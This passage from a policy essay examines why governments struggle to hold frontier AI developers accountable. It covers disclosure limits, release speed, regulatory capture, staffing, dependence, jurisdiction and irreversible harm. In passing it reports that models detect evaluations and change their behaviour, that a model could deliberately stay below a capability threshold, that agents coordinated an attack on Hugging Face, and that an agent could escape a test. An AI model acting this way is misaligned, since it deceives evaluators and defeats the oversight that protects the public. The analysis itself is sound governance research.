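Two of these ratings are weak evidence about frontier developers. The British institute's rating is based on how openly it reports its own work to Parliament and the public, not on whether developers must answer to it. The European rating partly reflects slow national governments, but the European Commission itself enforces the rules on frontier models, and could not do so until August 2026.

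Rost's argument about different kinds of secrecy is more useful. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Trade secrecy hides how it works, but if the law made the company disclose the method, any trained statistician could check it. Disclosure is less effective with a frontier model that can tell when it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Rost cites research in which models detected tests with nearly 80% accuracy. An evaluator with the model's weights and training logs might still be unable to predict what it would do in ordinary use.

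This is a convincing point about prediction, but disclosure can still help outsiders explain what has already happened. METR worked out how OpenAI's agents organised their attack on Hugging Face by studying what the agents wrote to one another. Records of a model's ordinary work can also show that it behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

Rost rated the six cases alone, and he offers his patterns as hypotheses. The most capable systems in his sample also have some of the weakest oversight, so he can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of weak oversight. Voluntary commitments may fail because they are voluntary, whatever the models can do. He acknowledges that ranking the cases by the age of the institution would fit his results about as well. The FDA, which has regulated since 1906, shows less strain than the courts, although it oversees more sophisticated software.

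The knowledge gap mainly damages answerability, because officials who can't follow an explanation can't challenge it. It does less damage to enforceability. As Rost notes, a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works, though a judge may later want to know why the order was necessary.

Officials could narrow the gap by using AI systems. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) bases its rules for this on how courts review expert agencies. Judges often can't tell whether an agency got the science right, so they check that it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. Similarly, an AI system could follow clear instructions to research when a model needs a full evaluation, then propose a threshold and explain it. An accountable official would decide whether to accept the proposal.

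Caputo's plan is a preliminary sketch, but evaluators already use software for narrower tasks. The British institute has published Inspect, a set of tools for testing models, and METR used OpenAI's own models when it investigated OpenAI. But *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies supplying digital tools to an agency can gain some control over what the agency sees. A regulator that searched a developer's logs with that developer's own model would be relying on the company's product to find evidence against the company.

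AI tools may also increase the amount of work that needs checking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Suppose a developer's research produces 100 decisions a week that need review, and reviewers can check 60. If automation triples the number of decisions and doubles the number reviewers can check, the gap grows from 40 decisions a week to 180.

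### Releases that outpace investigations

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026 and its successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the American think tank the Hudson Institute. Investigations take much longer than the roughly two months between those releases. Italy's data protection authority issued its order against ChatGPT in March 2023 but did not announce a fine until December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal. During those 21 months, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1. Ireland's inquiry into Meta lasted from August 2020 to May 2023 and ended in the €1.2 billion fine.

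If a developer releases a model every two months, it will release about ten during a 21-month investigation. By the end, it may have withdrawn the model under investigation and abandoned the methods used to build it. This delay damages enforceability most, because an order to correct the model would come too late. It also harms answerability, because the people who made the decision may have left the company.

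Some of the delay protects companies from unfair decisions, so regulators can't simply abolish it. Cohen and colleagues consider adequate procedure essential to an agency's legitimacy. But they argue that extra rounds of consultation and appeal favour companies that can afford them, and that officials spend too much time preparing decisions to survive in court. Regular inspections are only a partial answer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's rules, notes that outside evaluations at set intervals are poorly suited to catching misuse that develops over a long period.

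The Italian authority moved quickly when it did not need a final finding, issuing its order first and finishing its investigation later. A legislature could make such early action more predictable by naming the triggers in advance. Rost suggests adapting the FDA's advance agreements on changes to medical devices. The rules for a frontier model would specify capability levels, testing methods and conditions for outside review, and any change beyond those limits would automatically bring in the regulator.

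Regulators have tried pre-set triggers with medical devices and banks, but not with frontier models. Developers' own frameworks contain similar thresholds, but usually no outsider decides whether a model has crossed one. Rost warns that a model able to recognise a test could deliberately stay below a threshold. Triggers based on events, such as an agent's escape from a test, would be harder to evade.

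### Capture and the shortage of staff

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, but did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss and how they think about them. Experts also mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

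Most of the interviewees were more worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none than that leading companies would seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, which critics of AI regulation often fear. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. A former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue about technical details. The staffer compared this with debating strategy against the military, which knows far more statistics and can always produce new ones.

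Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews also took place before any state had passed a frontier AI law, so they can't show whether companies influence the officials who now enforce those laws.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances that fitted patterns of capture. The most common patterns were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or disputed readings of existing laws such as copyright. These findings show that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but they are weaker evidence that companies succeed. The researchers also chose events where lobbying was likely to be in the news.

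Private regulators could be captured too. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and that the government would need robust funding to oversee them. Ball adds that AI companies might capture a central regulator, but so might the many established interests that advanced AI threatens.

An agency without its own experts has to rely on the industry's, which makes it easier for the industry to capture the agency. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The following year Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute. Anthropic's commitments to computing infrastructure average about $52 billion a year, more than 5,000 times the American institute's funding. The gap in salaries is smaller but still large. In 2025 the pay scale for most American civil servants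 stopped at $195,200, while Anthropic advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 plus shares.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Sixteen had the capacity to set and update standards, but only seven had the organisation, resources and ability to carry out their policies, and only five could control how developers deploy a model. Governments thus seem to find it easier to write rules than to apply them. Several commenters on the work of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models had similar doubts about California, and some thought rules might be counterproductive if the state lacked the expertise to use them.

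A shortage of experts mostly weakens answerability, because officials don't know what to ask. Regulatory capture weakens enforceability as well, because officials may choose not to use the powers they have.

Higher pay is the most practical remedy, and governments have tried it. Congress exempted banking regulators from the ordinary pay scale in 1989 and the securities regulator in 2002. The British institute has advertised senior research posts at £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance for technical talent. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. But good pay does not make officials willing to confront a company. The Office of Thrift Supervision was also exempt from the ordinary US pay scale, and it still failed to make Washington Mutual correct its problems.

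Hiring from the industry also creates connections that either side can use to influence the other. Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act. A long ban on former officials taking industry jobs would discourage such moves, but it would also deter some good candidates from joining the government.

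### Governments that depend on the developers

In July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer allowed to run its models on the US government's classified networks, according to Fried. The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked that designation in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic's request to suspend it.

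The government was therefore able to punish an important supplier, though it gave most agencies six months to find a replacement. But it punished Anthropic for restricting what its model could do, whereas a safety regulator would usually want more restrictions. Fried thinks the Pentagon mainly cared about who controls a military capability and whether the supply is reliable. A regulator that halted the same model for safety reasons could expect the Pentagon to object.

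Governments also depend on developers for tax revenue. In November 2025 California's Legislative Analyst's Office linked the state's strong income-tax receipts to investors' enthusiasm for AI. The state still sued OpenAI a year later, so dependence does not prevent every sanction. It probably matters more for severe sanctions, because closing a developer could noticeably affect a state's budget, while a $1 million fine would not.

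A developer can also present itself as a national asset. Fried says Washington increasingly treats frontier models, like advanced chips, as technology that affects its competition with China. Wei's interviewees reported that companies regularly told policymakers the United States had to avoid regulation to win an AI arms race. Officials who halt an American model must then defend themselves against the charge of helping China.

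This dependence damages enforceability because companies don't believe threats that would also hurt the government. If a company no longer expects punishment for withholding information, answerability suffers too. The best remedy is for the government to buy from several developers, as the Pentagon did in 2025 when it awarded contracts to four. Pre-set triggers would also help, because officials would not have to weigh the national interest again during each crisis, but a president or legislature determined to protect a developer could override them.

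### Moving across borders

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort while the state reviewed the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no such plans, and it stayed. Moving its headquarters would have gained it little, because the EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and New York's law covers models deployed in the state.

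A company can avoid such laws by not selling where they apply. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next models that handled both images and text in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. Leaving a large market is expensive, so most developers will probably comply unless complying is very costly. The risk is greater with models that a company never sells, since it can train and use them in whichever country requires the least disclosure.

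If a developer moves its staff and assets out of a regulator's reach, the regulator can neither compel answers nor collect fines. Only cooperation between governments can restore these powers.

American states have made the most progress toward coordinated regulation. California, New York and Illinois have such similar laws that a developer would gain little by moving among them. Fifteen attorneys general also wrote jointly to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. International rules vary more. South Korea's safety duties begin at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that a company operating in both markets might find its obligations incompatible. The difference in thresholds alone should not cause this, because a developer can follow the stricter rule everywhere.

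The IAEA shows that deeper cooperation can reward disclosure, since countries accept its inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. But a country can leave the underlying treaty with 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. Sanctions can also take decades. Rost notes that the agency's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but a test of an AI model can only show that it has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one.

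Governments have tried a looser form of cooperation on AI. In Seoul in May 2024 they agreed to form a network of safety institutes, some of which later tested models together. Rost reports that the network has weakened as the United States has withdrawn from commitments to joint testing.

### Harm that no sanction can undo

Irreversible harm weakens enforceability more than answerability. After a catastrophe, officials can still question the developer, but a fine can't bring back the dead or contain a virus that has already spread. Cohen and colleagues argue that most American agencies can't act as a precaution and must wait until the harm is large and often irreversible.

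In June 2026, the US government was able to make Anthropic suspend its models without waiting. Three days after the company released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version for the public, officials ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't identify its users' nationalities in real time, so it had switched off both models for everyone by the next morning.

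The government did not publicly explain its technical reasons. Anthropic said the problem was limited, resembled ones already found in other companies' models, and did not justify withdrawing a model used by millions of people. According to Fried, the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic reportedly agreed to strengthen its safeguards and give officials access to future models before release. If so, the power to halt a model also secured disclosure that no American statute had required.

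A regulator that delays releases before it has strong evidence of danger must accept many false alarms. Suppose a delay costs $500 million, and the model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the delay would prevent that disaster, it is worth $1 billion on average, twice what it costs. But in 99 cases out of 100 nothing would have gone wrong, and the developer could accuse the regulator of wasting $500 million. Officials who wait for stronger evidence avoid most of these complaints but may act too late to prevent the disaster.

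The calculation also assumes that officials can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, which they usually can't do for rare and unfamiliar dangers. At 0.1%, the delay would cost five times what it was worth. A short halt is easier to justify under this uncertainty, because it limits the damage if officials are wrong while the developer answers specific questions. Officials should have to publish their reasons and get a judge's approval to extend the halt.
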